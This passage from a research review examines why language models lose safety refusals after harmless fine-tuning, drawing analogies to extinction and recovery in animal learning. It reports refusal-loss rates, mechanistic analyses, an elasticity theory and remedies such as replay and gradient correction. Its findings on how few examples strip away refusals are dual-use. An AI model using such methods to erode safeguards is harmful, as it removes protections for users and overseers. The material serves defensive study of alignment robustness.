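In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested each model as released, after extra training on 256 safety examples, and after extra training on about 10,000 refusals. They then fine-tuned every version on 100 to 5,000 examples from Alpaca or a similar dataset called Dolly, with five passes through the data. They measured the share of Qi's harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, using another language model to classify the answers.

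In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. Guo and colleagues compared this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

new weights = W + s·B·A,

where s is a fixed scaling factor. In their setup, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

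| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama | 256 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama | 10,000 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen | none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen | 256 | 0.0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
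| Qwen | 10,000 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

With full fine-tuning, 100 harmless examples were enough to make every version answer most harmful requests. Training used 20 examples per step and five passes, so the weights were updated only 25 times. With LoRA, the same examples had little effect on most versions, and the two released models refused slightly more than before.

Pavlov reported that recovery takes longer after deeper extinction. Extra refusal training did not consistently help in this way here. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, the Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals answered fewer harmful requests than the released version, but the corresponding Qwen version answered slightly more.

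The rates are much higher than those in Qi's experiment, probably in part because of the training settings. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate 2.5 times as high as the one Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2, and they updated the weights after fewer examples. Qi and colleagues had found that both changes tend to weaken refusals further. *DataRx* (2026) also reports that the learning rate matters, but a Mistral model whose refusals were already weak lost many of them even at a low learning rate.

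### A refusal signal that loses to compliance

A fine-tuned model might answer a harmful request because it no longer recognises the request as harmful. According to the routing account of refusal, the model instead still recognises the harm, but this recognition no longer leads it to refuse. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) presents evidence that detecting a concept and acting on it are separate processes that training connects.

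*How Alignment Routes* (2026) traces this connection in Qwen3-8B. A signal for sensitive content forms in layers 15 and 16. An attention head, a small component that moves information between tokens, passes the signal on, and other heads strengthen it until the model refuses. The same type of analysis covered only two other models and two kinds of content, political censorship and harmful requests.

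Guo and colleagues looked for the refusal signal with a "logit lens". This method takes the model's internal numbers after each layer and converts them into token scores, as if that layer were the last. The researchers chose one set of tokens that typically begin a refusal and another that typically begin a compliant answer, and calculated

margin = highest score of a refusal token − highest score of a compliance token.

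In the Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals, the margin became positive in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and further, so the margin stayed negative.

They then used activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one model into another. For the same harmful request, they replaced the fine-tuned model's numbers at one layer with those of the model before fine-tuning. The effect of a patch is

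(margin after patching − fine-tuned margin) / (original margin − fine-tuned margin).

If the original margin is 6 and the fine-tuned margin is −4, a patch that raises the margin to 1 has an effect of 0.5. Patching the final layer restored 96.9 percent of the original margin.

That figure is weak evidence about where the fault lies, because a patch after the final layer almost copies the original model's output. All that remains after that layer is to rescale the numbers and convert them into token scores. Patches at earlier layers restored less, which is more informative. The fine-tuned model received intact numbers from the original, but its later layers still shifted them towards compliance. However, the patches covered only the position where the answer begins, so the later layers could still draw on the fine-tuned model's own processing of the request.

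Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small changes in the weights. In one part of the final layer, this sensitivity was 11.2 times as high after fine-tuning, compared with only 1.2 times as high for answers to science questions. They conclude that refusals depend on a fragile path near the output.

However, their measure uses the squared gradient of the refusal's log-probability, which tends to grow as refusals become less likely. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This is 0.01 when p is 99 percent and 0.9 when p is 10 percent. Some of the sharpening could therefore result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it.

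### Ten examples as a reminder

If the refusal signal survives fine-tuning, a little safety training should be enough to restore refusals, just as a brief reminder can suppress an extinguished response in an animal that still remembers extinction. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0 percent. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, it took 50 safety examples.

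*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on dialogue summaries raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 30.9 percent. Ten passes of further training on a single example, in which the model declines to explain how to bypass security checks, lowered the rate to 0, and the model summarised dialogues as well as before. One refusal about security can't teach a model which other requests are harmful, so the model must still have had that knowledge.

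But the knowledge may come from pretraining rather than refusal training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that moral understanding forms in pretraining and survives post-training, and that refusal relies on only a narrow part of it. A model that had lost every trace of its refusal training could therefore still recognize harmful requests, and would only have to learn to refuse them.

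That part is easy to learn. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a pretrained Llama model to answer harmful requests with one fixed refusal and, in a separate run, with an unrelated sentence. Each time, the model learned the reply almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also gave it to harmful requests outside the training set. Ten examples are still very few, but only a comparison with a model that never had refusal training would show how much of the speed comes from the original behavior having survived suppression.

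Guo and colleagues also restored many refusals without changing any weights, by making the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This lowered the rate of harmful answers from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the version with 10,000 extra refusals.

A refusal naturally follows an apology even in a model without safety training, so the phrase might produce refusals directly as well as by cueing what the model had learned. The visual signal in the extinction experiments raises a similar doubt, because rats may have learned to treat it as a sign of safety. But the apology worked much better in the model with more refusal training, which suggests that some effect of that training had survived.

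### Growth, damage or new learning

Refusal loss under full fine-tuning didn't grow with the interval over the range that Guo and colleagues tested. In five of the six versions, the rate was lower after 5,000 examples than after 100. They found the same plateau in a Llama model that had learned to refuse through preference training. Its rate was 67.0 percent after 100 examples and 67.9 percent after 5,000. Any gradual growth happened within the first 25 updates. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports a peak at 50 to 100 examples followed by a decline, but its harmless examples were specially selected.

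The LoRA results are closer to the pattern in animals. In all six versions, the rate was higher after 5,000 examples than after 100, and in the Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals, it rose gradually as the number of examples increased.

The second problem with full fine-tuning is that it damages the model's general abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the released Llama model scored 68.6 percent before fine-tuning, 55.0 percent after 100 examples and 28.0 percent after 5,000, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The rats with brain damage that Lebron describes also lost the effect of extinction, but from an injury rather than a delay.

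Guo and colleagues argue that refusals are more fragile than other abilities. They trained Llama on science questions and then on 100 Alpaca examples, and its accuracy on science questions fell only from 90.9 to 77.4 percent. But the released model had scored 92.6 percent before any of this training, so it had learned most of its ability to answer the questions earlier. Refusals may be more fragile because the model learned them more recently. Some researchers attribute the tendency to lose newer learning more easily to the "elasticity" of models. A fairer comparison would use a skill that the model learned at the same stage as its refusals.

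Other results show more clearly that a model can lose refusals without becoming generally less capable. After LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the released Llama model answered 44.8 percent of harmful requests, but its MMLU score was still 65.3 percent. In *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on database queries raised its rate of harmful answers from 0 to 12.4 percent and left its MMLU score at about 86.4 percent.

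Neither result rules out new learning. Alpaca consists of requests followed by helpful answers, so every example trains the model to comply. If the original response is to comply with any request, this interval contains examples of that response and fails the second of the five tests. In the rat experiment, this would be like teaching the rat during the delay that other tones signal a shock.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, found that the loss of refusals depends on the fine-tuning task. They trained a pretrained Llama-2 model to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned copies of it with LoRA on different tasks. The copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems answered 66.0 percent of harmful requests, while the copy trained to classify 5,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative answered 6.2 percent. Solving a problem step by step is closer to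 answering a harmful request in detail than choosing a label is. The two intervals also differed in the amount of text, because each mathematics example was much longer.

A control could separate new learning from recovery. A researcher would take a pretrained model without any assistant training and fine-tune it on the same 100 Alpaca examples. If it then answered harmful requests as often as the fine-tuned assistant, the examples would be enough to teach compliance, and recovery would not be needed to explain the result. Plain text without any requests would also be a better stand-in for elapsed time than the Alpaca examples, because it gives the model no direct practice in following requests.

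### Training that pushes against refusals

Harmless training during the interval may also weaken refusals more directly. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the gradients of harmless mathematics and programming data mostly pointed against the gradient of safety data. When they do, g·h is negative, where g is the gradient of the error on the harmless data and h is the gradient of the error on refusals, so each small training step on the harmless data makes refusals less likely.

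Guo and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful training data. The released Llama model still answered 52.7 percent of harmful requests after training on them, compared with 76.2 percent after training on random examples. They conclude that conflicting gradients worsen the loss of refusals but are not necessary for it.

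However, they ranked the examples only once, before fine-tuning, and gradients change as the weights move. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, built a theory on this point. They assume that refusals are sensitive to only a few directions in weight space and that harmless training at first moves almost at right angles to them. If the curvature of the new task's error then bends the path towards the sensitive directions, the weighted distance along them grows at least as fast as γt²/2, where t is training time and γ measures the bending. The loss of safety grows with half the square of this distance, so early in training it is at least about

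½ (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time would then multiply this lower bound by 16. A model could seem safe for a while and then lose its refusals quickly.

The theory predicts that the loss grows with the interval, but only near the start. Springer and colleagues also measure the loss as a change in the model's probabilities, which need not follow the same curve as the share of harmful requests it answers. Their experiments supported the assumption about a few sensitive directions, and they found that overlap with these directions helped predict the harm from full fine-tuning. They did not test the fourth-power law itself, and the overlap did not clearly predict the harm from LoRA.

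### What replay and other remedies preserve

If harmless training drifts into conflict with refusals, correcting its direction at every step should protect them better than choosing good examples at the start. One method that Alssum and colleagues tested, A-GEM, does this. It keeps some refusal examples and calculates h from them during fine-tuning. Whenever g·h is negative, it replaces g with

g − (g·h / |h|²) h,

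which removes the conflicting part. After the 5,000 mathematics problems, the rate of harmful answers was 0.9 percent instead of 66.0.

A-GEM comes from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Alssum and colleagues regard the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting and compare several remedies from this field. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that their Llama-2 model answered after training on harmless data.

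| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| Replay (DER) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Gradient correction (A-GEM) | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Matching internal states (LwF) | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Merging models (MagMax) | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| Protecting important weights (EWC) | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |

DER mixes stored harmful requests into the new training. For each request x, it also stores the token scores z that the model gave before fine-tuning, and then minimises

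error on the new task + λ |f(x) − z|²,

where f(x) stands for the model's current scores and λ sets the strength of the second term. This keeps practising the suppression during the interval, as repeated tests of the same rats would have done in Quirk's experiment. Replay can therefore protect refusals, but it can't show how long they would last without practice.

LwF is more informative about whether refusals need rehearsal, because it stores no harmful requests. It keeps the model's activations on the new task's data close to what they were before fine-tuning. Most refusals survived, so they don't need rehearsal as long as the model's internal processing stays nearly the same. EWC penalises changes to individual weights in proportion to their estimated importance for refusals. It protected far fewer refusals during mathematics training and cut the model's programming score from 20.7 to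 8.5 percent.

When a tenth of the mathematics training data was harmful, the model trained with the replay method DER refused 14.4 percent of harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. But DER needed few stored examples. Reducing them from 250 to 50 raised the rate of harmful answers only from 2.3 to 3.5 percent with the same training data.

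Adding refusals to the training data is less reliable. When Qi and colleagues added as many as 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave harmful answers to about 20 percent of requests, compared with 31.8 percent without them. Those examples came from another research group's dataset. Alssum and colleagues replayed examples from the model's own refusal training, which may partly explain their better results.

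The wording of refusals also affects how well they survive harmless fine-tuning. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, pretrained models learned to give either stock refusals or explanations of why the particular request was harmful, and then trained on 10,000 harmless examples. In Llama-3-8B, the rate of harmful answers rose from 41.9 to 79.8 percent with stock refusals and from 35.1 to 60.6 percent with explanations. In a Mistral model, it rose by about 60 percentage points in both cases, from 23.9 to 86.5 percent with stock refusals and from 10.5 to 70.1 percent with explanations, so the benefit of explanations was mainly a lower starting rate.

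## Why the latest training tends to be lost first

Developers usually wait until near the end of training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and they use far fewer examples than in pretraining. If further training weakens what the model learned late faster than what it learned early, older behaviour can return without being retrained. This would work like the two-rate example of extinction, with training steps in place of days.

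Alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend, could fade faster than pretraining for several reasons. It comes later, uses less data, and may be shallower, meaning that a smaller change in the weights is enough to undo it. These differences occur together in an ordinary assistant, so when it loses its refusals after harmless fine-tuning, we can't tell which difference is responsible.

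### The elasticity theory

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fragility of alignment to the amount of data. The paper uses "elasticity" to mean a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour under further training.

The argument starts from data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because an efficient code gives the shortest labels to the most likely tokens. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit if p is 1/2 and about 10 bits if p is 1/1,000. Training raises the probability of the correct tokens, so it shortens the compressed text.

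Ji and colleagues treat everything the model has learned from as a single pool. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a little further training data. If |D| is the size of a dataset and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of a certain text in each of them, its probability in the pool is

p = (|D₁| p₁ + |D₂| p₂ + |D₃| p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|).

A model with limited capacity compresses the pool best by fitting D₁ closely, even if it fits D₂ less well. According to the paper's main theorem, adding a little new data changes the compression of D₂ about |D₁|/|D₂| times as fast as that of D₁, up to a constant factor. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment, the effect on alignment is about 1,000 times as large as the effect on pretraining.

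They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the stiffer spring stretches less. In the model, the size of a dataset corresponds to stiffness:

|D₁| × ΔK₁ ≈ |D₂| × ΔK₂.

Here ΔK is the change in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs and each dataset. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With a ratio of 1,000, the alignment spring accounts for 99.9 percent of the stretch.

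The formula has no term for training order, so it predicts that a small dataset is fragile whether the model learned it first or last. Its only explanation for why alignment fades faster is the amount of data. Taken literally, the formula also makes it hard to explain why alignment works at all. If the alignment data make up 0.1 percent of the pool, they should have little influence on the model, unless the pretraining data hardly cover the same requests. Real assistants follow their alignment training largely because it came last, and treating all the data as one pool ignores that order.

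The theorem also has a problem with its sign. It defines compression as a constant minus the compressed length, so a rise should mean that the model compresses the data better. Ji and colleagues derive a rise for both datasets but interpret it as a deterioration. The theorem therefore supports a difference in speed between the datasets more clearly than a loss of alignment.

### Tests that train against the alignment

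The theory predicts "resistance" and "rebound". Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour when developers try to change it. Rebound means that the more thoroughly a model has been aligned, the faster it returns towards its pretrained behaviour when training reverses direction.

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each one at three successive points. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones, and later versions on answers written by earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers produced the lower training error in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. A lower error doesn't necessarily mean that the model resists alignment, because the earlier versions' answers may be easier to predict and the later versions had had more training.

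In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models given more of the first training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then slowed. Larger models and models with more pretraining data also declined faster at the start.

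The second stage of these tests trained the models to do the opposite of the first, so the tests don't show what happens during a neutral interval. In an animal experiment, that second stage would be closer to resuming the shocks than to waiting. A model that writes negative reviews after training on 2,000 negative reviews may just have learned from them. Larger and better pretrained models may also decline faster because they learn faster from any new data.

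A simple return to pretraining doesn't explain the worse final scores either. If models move back toward the pretrained state at a rate proportional to their distance from it, a model that starts further away moves faster but never overtakes one that starts closer.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* offers an explanation of rebound that doesn't depend on the size of the pretraining data. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers in the new data and lowers that of whatever the model currently says. The second effect is strongest when the model concentrates its probability on a few answers. In the simplest version of the theory, where training on one answer has no side effects on others, the rebound force is

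−a Σ pᵢ² + (1 − a) Σ qᵢ².

Here a is the probability of an aligned answer, pᵢ is the probability of next token i among aligned answers, and qᵢ is the probability of the same token among other answers. Suppose a is 0.9 and the other answers have ten equally likely first tokens. If aligned answers have only two equally likely first tokens, the force is −0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.44. If they also have ten, it is −0.08. The new data add a second force, which can strengthen or outweigh the first.

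On this account, long training on similar examples makes a model's answers narrower and therefore easier to reverse. This could explain why Ji's most heavily trained models fell furthest. It also fits the finding that, in one Llama model, varied explanations survived fine-tuning on harmless data somewhat better than stock refusals.

The force works in both directions, so a strongly misaligned model should rebound too. Ji and colleagues found a rebound when they trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second. Since a pretrained model writes both kinds of review, that result is compatible with either theory.

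*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* also reports that when later training weakens a model's visible alignment, the model regains it faster than it first acquired it. The effect appeared in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and the tone of reviews. It resembles the faster second extinction in Quirk's rats and suggests that some of the alignment remains after it seems to be lost.

### Which harmless examples do the damage

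In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied the elasticity theory to harmless data, which is closer to what we need for the interval. They reasoned that an example is most likely to pull a model back towards pretraining when the model's aligned answer differs most from the target answer. Such examples have large gradients, so each one calls for a large change in the weights.

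Two assistants were fine-tuned on 3,000 examples from the instruction dataset Dolly, which were either those with the largest gradients, those closest to the median, or a random sample. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got past the models' safety training, and how far each model diverged from its pretrained and aligned versions.

| Model | Examples | Harmful requests answered | Divergence from pretrained | Divergence from aligned |
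|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 18.4 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 12.7 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Near the median | 5.8 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 15.1 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 9.8 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Near the median | 4.9 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Before fine-tuning, the rates were 2.1 percent for Qwen and 3.2 percent for Llama. The examples with the largest gradients did the most damage and left both models closest to their pretrained versions, as the theory predicts.

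But the change may be mainly stylistic. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with large gradients were typically classification and closed questions, whose short answers differ from an assistant's usual long ones. Training on them could make an assistant's answers resemble a pretrained model's in form without reviving any particular old behaviour. Training on short answers isn't always the most damaging, either. In Alssum's experiments, training on film-review labels reduced refusals far less than training on long mathematical solutions did.

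Bach and colleagues also compared the gradients with the direction in weight space that leads from the aligned model back to the pretrained one. In parts of the last layer, gradients from the high-gradient examples pointed slightly more in that direction, with a cosine of 0.119 compared with 0.104 in one part of Qwen, but there was no such difference in the middle layers. But training moves the weights against the gradient, so unless the researchers reversed its sign first, these numbers would mean that training moved the models away from the pretrained ones. They call this evidence preliminary, and their method of leaving out high-gradient examples doesn't depend on it.

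### Forgetting the task but not the facts

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, offer a rival explanation for sudden losses. In their view, doing a task requires both the underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. New training can disrupt task alignment while leaving the knowledge intact, which they call "spurious forgetting".

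They tested this with invented people, so they knew exactly what the model had learned and when. The model first learned statements about 100,000 people's birthdays, employers and other details. It then learned to answer questions about the same people (Task 0), and finally about 20,000 new people (Task 1).

Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within the first 150 of Task 1's 62,500 training steps. To find out whether the model had also lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues took copies of it at different points, retrained them for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100 percent in copies from the first 150 steps and still 96 percent in copies from the end of Task 1. Because the retraining questions didn't contain the answers to the test questions, the model must have retained those facts.

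The changes in the weights also suggest that a connection was lost. During the first 150 steps, training changed the weights in almost the same directions as Task 0 had, which suggests that it was undoing Task 0. Later steps changed them in very different directions, especially in the lowest layers. When Zheng and colleagues kept the lowest layers fixed during Task 1, final accuracy on Task 0 rose from 11 to 44 percent. Replaying a fifth of the old questions raised it to 77 percent.

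The amount of data alone doesn't easily explain this experiment. The model trained for 80,000 steps in pretraining and 62,500 on Task 0, and both stages covered the same people, so the elasticity formula would predict only a modest difference in how fast the two stages fade. But Zheng and colleagues began pretraining with a learning rate 200 times as high as in Task 0, so each Task 0 step made much smaller changes. Task 0 may have been easy to undo because the model learned it less deeply.

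Spurious forgetting resembles the routing account of refusal, in which the model still recognises harm but no longer acts on it. After Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Qi's ten obedience examples, it answered 99.8 percent of harmful requests. Training it on ten refusals lowered that to 0.8 percent. Neither this experiment nor Guo's with ten safety examples included a comparison with a model that never had refusal training.

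Lost skills can also return without retraining on the original task. Zheng and colleagues trained an assistant on eight tasks in succession. The second was to classify the tone of statements about monetary policy. The assistant's accuracy on that task was 71 percent just after it was trained on it, 37 percent after the fourth task and 0 percent after the fifth, which consisted of science questions. It rose to 62 percent after the sixth, which consisted of arithmetic problems.

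Random guessing would get some classifications right, so a score of zero suggests that the model was answering in the wrong form. The arithmetic stage may have restored a suitable form of answer without strengthening the model's knowledge of monetary policy. The small network studied by Palit and colleagues shows how answers can disappear and return in this way. At the lowest point of its collapse, the network still ranked the correct answer first for most old facts when the only candidates were answers to old facts in the same set.

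### A search skill that came back

In *ACLArena*, a study of AI agents, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a pretrained Qwen model with 8 billion weights on a longer sequence of skills: mathematics, then searching Wikipedia, then customer service for an online shop, and finally following precise instructions. They tested all four skills after each stage.

On Natural Questions, the benchmark that supplied training questions for the search stage, accuracy fell from 45.2 to 14.6 percent after the e-commerce stage. It then rose to 33.5 percent after the last stage. That stage used reinforcement learning on instructions, where a program could check whether the model had followed them, and included no search training.

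The model therefore recovered its search ability without practising searching again. But learning to follow instructions may help with searching even without earlier search training. Wang and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the pretrained model only on instructions, and its results show how much of the improvement occurs without that earlier training. The table includes averages for other search benchmarks. Single-hop questions require one fact, and multi-hop questions require several in succession.

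| Training | Natural Questions | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 13.3 | 22.3 | 11.1 |
| After mathematics | 22.0 | 38.7 | 22.8 |
| After search | 45.2 | 52.9 | 37.4 |
| After e-commerce | 14.6 | 13.2 | 9.4 |
| After instructions | 33.5 | 44.9 | 25.0 |
| Instructions only | 26.4 | 45.1 | 25.3 |

On the single-hop and multi-hop benchmarks, the copy trained only on instructions did as well as the model trained on all four stages. Instruction training is therefore enough to explain these scores, even if the model recovered none of its lost search skill. On Natural Questions, the model trained on all four stages scored 7.1 points higher. Some of the search training may have survived there, but training on mathematics alone had also raised this score by 8.7 points. A copy trained on every stage except search would show whether the search stage contributed anything.

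The study doesn't show that the most recent skill is lost first, either. By the end of the e-commerce stage, the model had lost its gains in both mathematics and search, although it had learned mathematics before search. The e-commerce skill was the newest when instruction training began, and it declined only from 34.0 to 29.6 percent.

The kind of training may explain this better than its order does. The e-commerce stage began with supervised training, which typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did. The instruction stage used only reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues tested just one order of the four stages, so we can't separate the effect of a stage's position from the effect of its content.

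### A trace of training order

A network can retain information about when it learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model in six stages of equal size. Each stage contained facts about different famous people, with random strings in place of their names so that the model couldn't use what it knew from pretraining.

The researchers then asked about the people in a new way and averaged the model's internal numbers for each stage. Plotted in a suitable two-dimensional view, the six averages lay on a line in the order of training. A simple classifier using these internal numbers could tell the first stage from the last with about 90 percent accuracy, even for people who were not in its training data. It was less accurate at telling neighbouring stages apart, especially the oldest ones.

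A stage's position on the line depends mainly on when the model was last trained on it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated an earlier stage at the end, its average moved to the most recent position. But training on a stage for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved its average toward that position, so the signal reflects both recency and the amount of training. Some of the signal remained after 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

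The positions record the order of training but not how much time has passed, because they change only when training changes the weights. Nothing in the experiment shows that the model can tell whether a stage ended an hour ago or a month ago.

The latent-cause account of extinction needs some record of how old each experience is, and a signal like this could in principle provide one. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't show that a model relies on the signal when old and new behaviour conflict. They had to fine-tune the model to identify the stage in which it had learned about a person, and it was then right about 80 percent of the time.

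### Separating order, volume and depth

When training stages are equal in size and kind, a model tends to retain the latest one best. Zheng and colleagues trained an assistant on ten batches of 1,000 facts in sequence, with 20 passes through each. Afterward, it scored 21 percent on the first batch, 58 percent on the fifth, 93 percent on the ninth and nearly 100 percent on the tenth.

The first batch was also followed by the most training, so the final scores alone exaggerate the effect of age. But the difference remains if we look only at the tenth batch, during which the model lost 12 percent of its remaining score on the first batch and 7 percent of its remaining score on the ninth. Late training is therefore not fragile just because it came late. If alignment fades faster than pretraining, the reason is more likely to be the small amount of data, the shallowness of the learning or the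 content of the later training.

Palit's network shows how much the content can matter. Its two sets of old facts were the same age, but later training made recall of one collapse and barely changed recall of the other.

Some studies have moved safety training earlier. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares models that learned to reflect on safety only in post-training with models that also learned to in pretraining. Harmful fine-tuning quickly erased the habit in the first group, but the second group kept it longer. However, both groups stayed robust under harmless fine-tuning, and the second had received more safety training in total.

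Introducing safety data earlier in pretraining isn't always better. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that early safety data made models easier to steer, but that a later start could make them more robust after harmless fine-tuning. The amount of safety data varied with the starting point, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order either.

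*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) varied the order of aligned and misaligned data in pretraining, then gave all the models the same kind of alignment training. Afterwards, the models behaved almost equally well in ordinary use, but prompts designed to bring out misalignment were less successful in those trained on more of the misaligned data late in pretraining. This suggests that when a model first learns something also affects how much of it remains after later training.

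A cleaner test would teach a model two conflicting responses to the same invented cue. The first stage would teach response A and the second would replace it with response B. The researcher would then continue training on plain text unrelated to either response, and test the model at several points. The two explanations make different predictions when the sizes of the stages change:

| Data for A, learned first | Data for B, learned second | If the smaller set fades faster | If the later set fades faster |
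|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | A returns | A returns |
| Small | Large | B persists | A returns |
| Equal | Equal | No clear advantage | A returns |

Ordinary assistants are in the first row, where the predictions are the same. The second row is the informative one, and it describes the reverse of how developers train assistants.

To test depth, the researcher would keep the order and the datasets fixed, vary the learning rate in the second stage, and train every version until B was equally common in all of them. If A returned sooner after training at a lower learning rate, depth would matter even when behaviour at the start of the interval was the same. Half of the models should learn the two responses with their roles swapped, in case one is easier to learn. A control group should learn only B.

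## What a frozen model can register of a delay

Further training on any content changes a model's weights. A delay can affect a frozen model only through its context, either because more text separates the suppression from the test or because the text shows that the date has changed.

Learning and suppression can also happen within a single context. A user might tell a model to answer a made-up code word with a certain reply, then withdraw the rule ten messages later. The model's response to the code word changes twice, although its weights stay the same. The question is whether thousands of words about something else could then bring back the taught reply.

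### Attention as a store of cues and outcomes

A language model connects distant parts of its context through attention. For every token, an attention layer computes a key, a value and a query, each a list of numbers. The key works like a label and the value like the content filed under it. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and returns a mixture of their values, weighted toward those whose keys match best.

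*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) treats keys as cues and values as outcomes. A key stored with a value corresponds to a tone paired with a shock, and a later query that matches the key corresponds to a test with the tone alone. The comparison is exact for linear attention, a family of designs that adds all the pairs into one table of numbers, the memory state S, instead of keeping each pair separately.

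One of these designs, DeltaNet, updates its state with the delta rule:

S_new = S + η kᵀ(v − kS).

Here k is the key, v is the value and η is the learning rate. The product kS is the outcome that the state currently predicts for this key, so the bracket is the prediction error. The Rescorla-Wagner rule for animals has the same form:

ΔV = η xᵀ(λ − xV),

where x lists the cues present on a trial, λ is the outcome and V contains the strengths of the cues. Replacing x with k, λ with v and V with S turns this into the DeltaNet update.

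Suppose a cue has a strength of 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and the cue now appears without its outcome. The error is 0 minus the current strength, so each trial halves the strength, which falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125.

Now let other items follow. An item with key b changes the response to the original cue a by

η (a·b)(v − bS).

If the two keys are unrelated, meaning at right angles, a·b is zero and the response stays at 0.125 no matter how many such items follow.

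Qiao proves that recovery is impossible under these conditions for three versions of linear attention:

| Update rule | Effect of an unrewarded trial on the cue's strength | Effect of an unrelated item |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | None | None |
| Addition with decay | Shrinks by a fixed factor | Shrinks by the same factor |
| Delta rule | Moves towards zero | None |

The proof assumes a single memory state and intervening keys at right angles to the extinguished cue, so it doesn't cover networks with several layers or intervening items that resemble the cue.

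### One overwritten trace or two competing ones

In the delta-rule example, the state holds one number for the cue, and extinction overwrites it. A strength of 0.125 could belong to a cue that once had a strength of 1 or to one that was only ever learned weakly, so the state contains nothing that could restore the higher value. Qiao confirmed this by pairing an extinguished cue with its outcome once more. The response was only 1.06 times as strong as the response to a new cue after one pairing, so the earlier learning barely sped up relearning.

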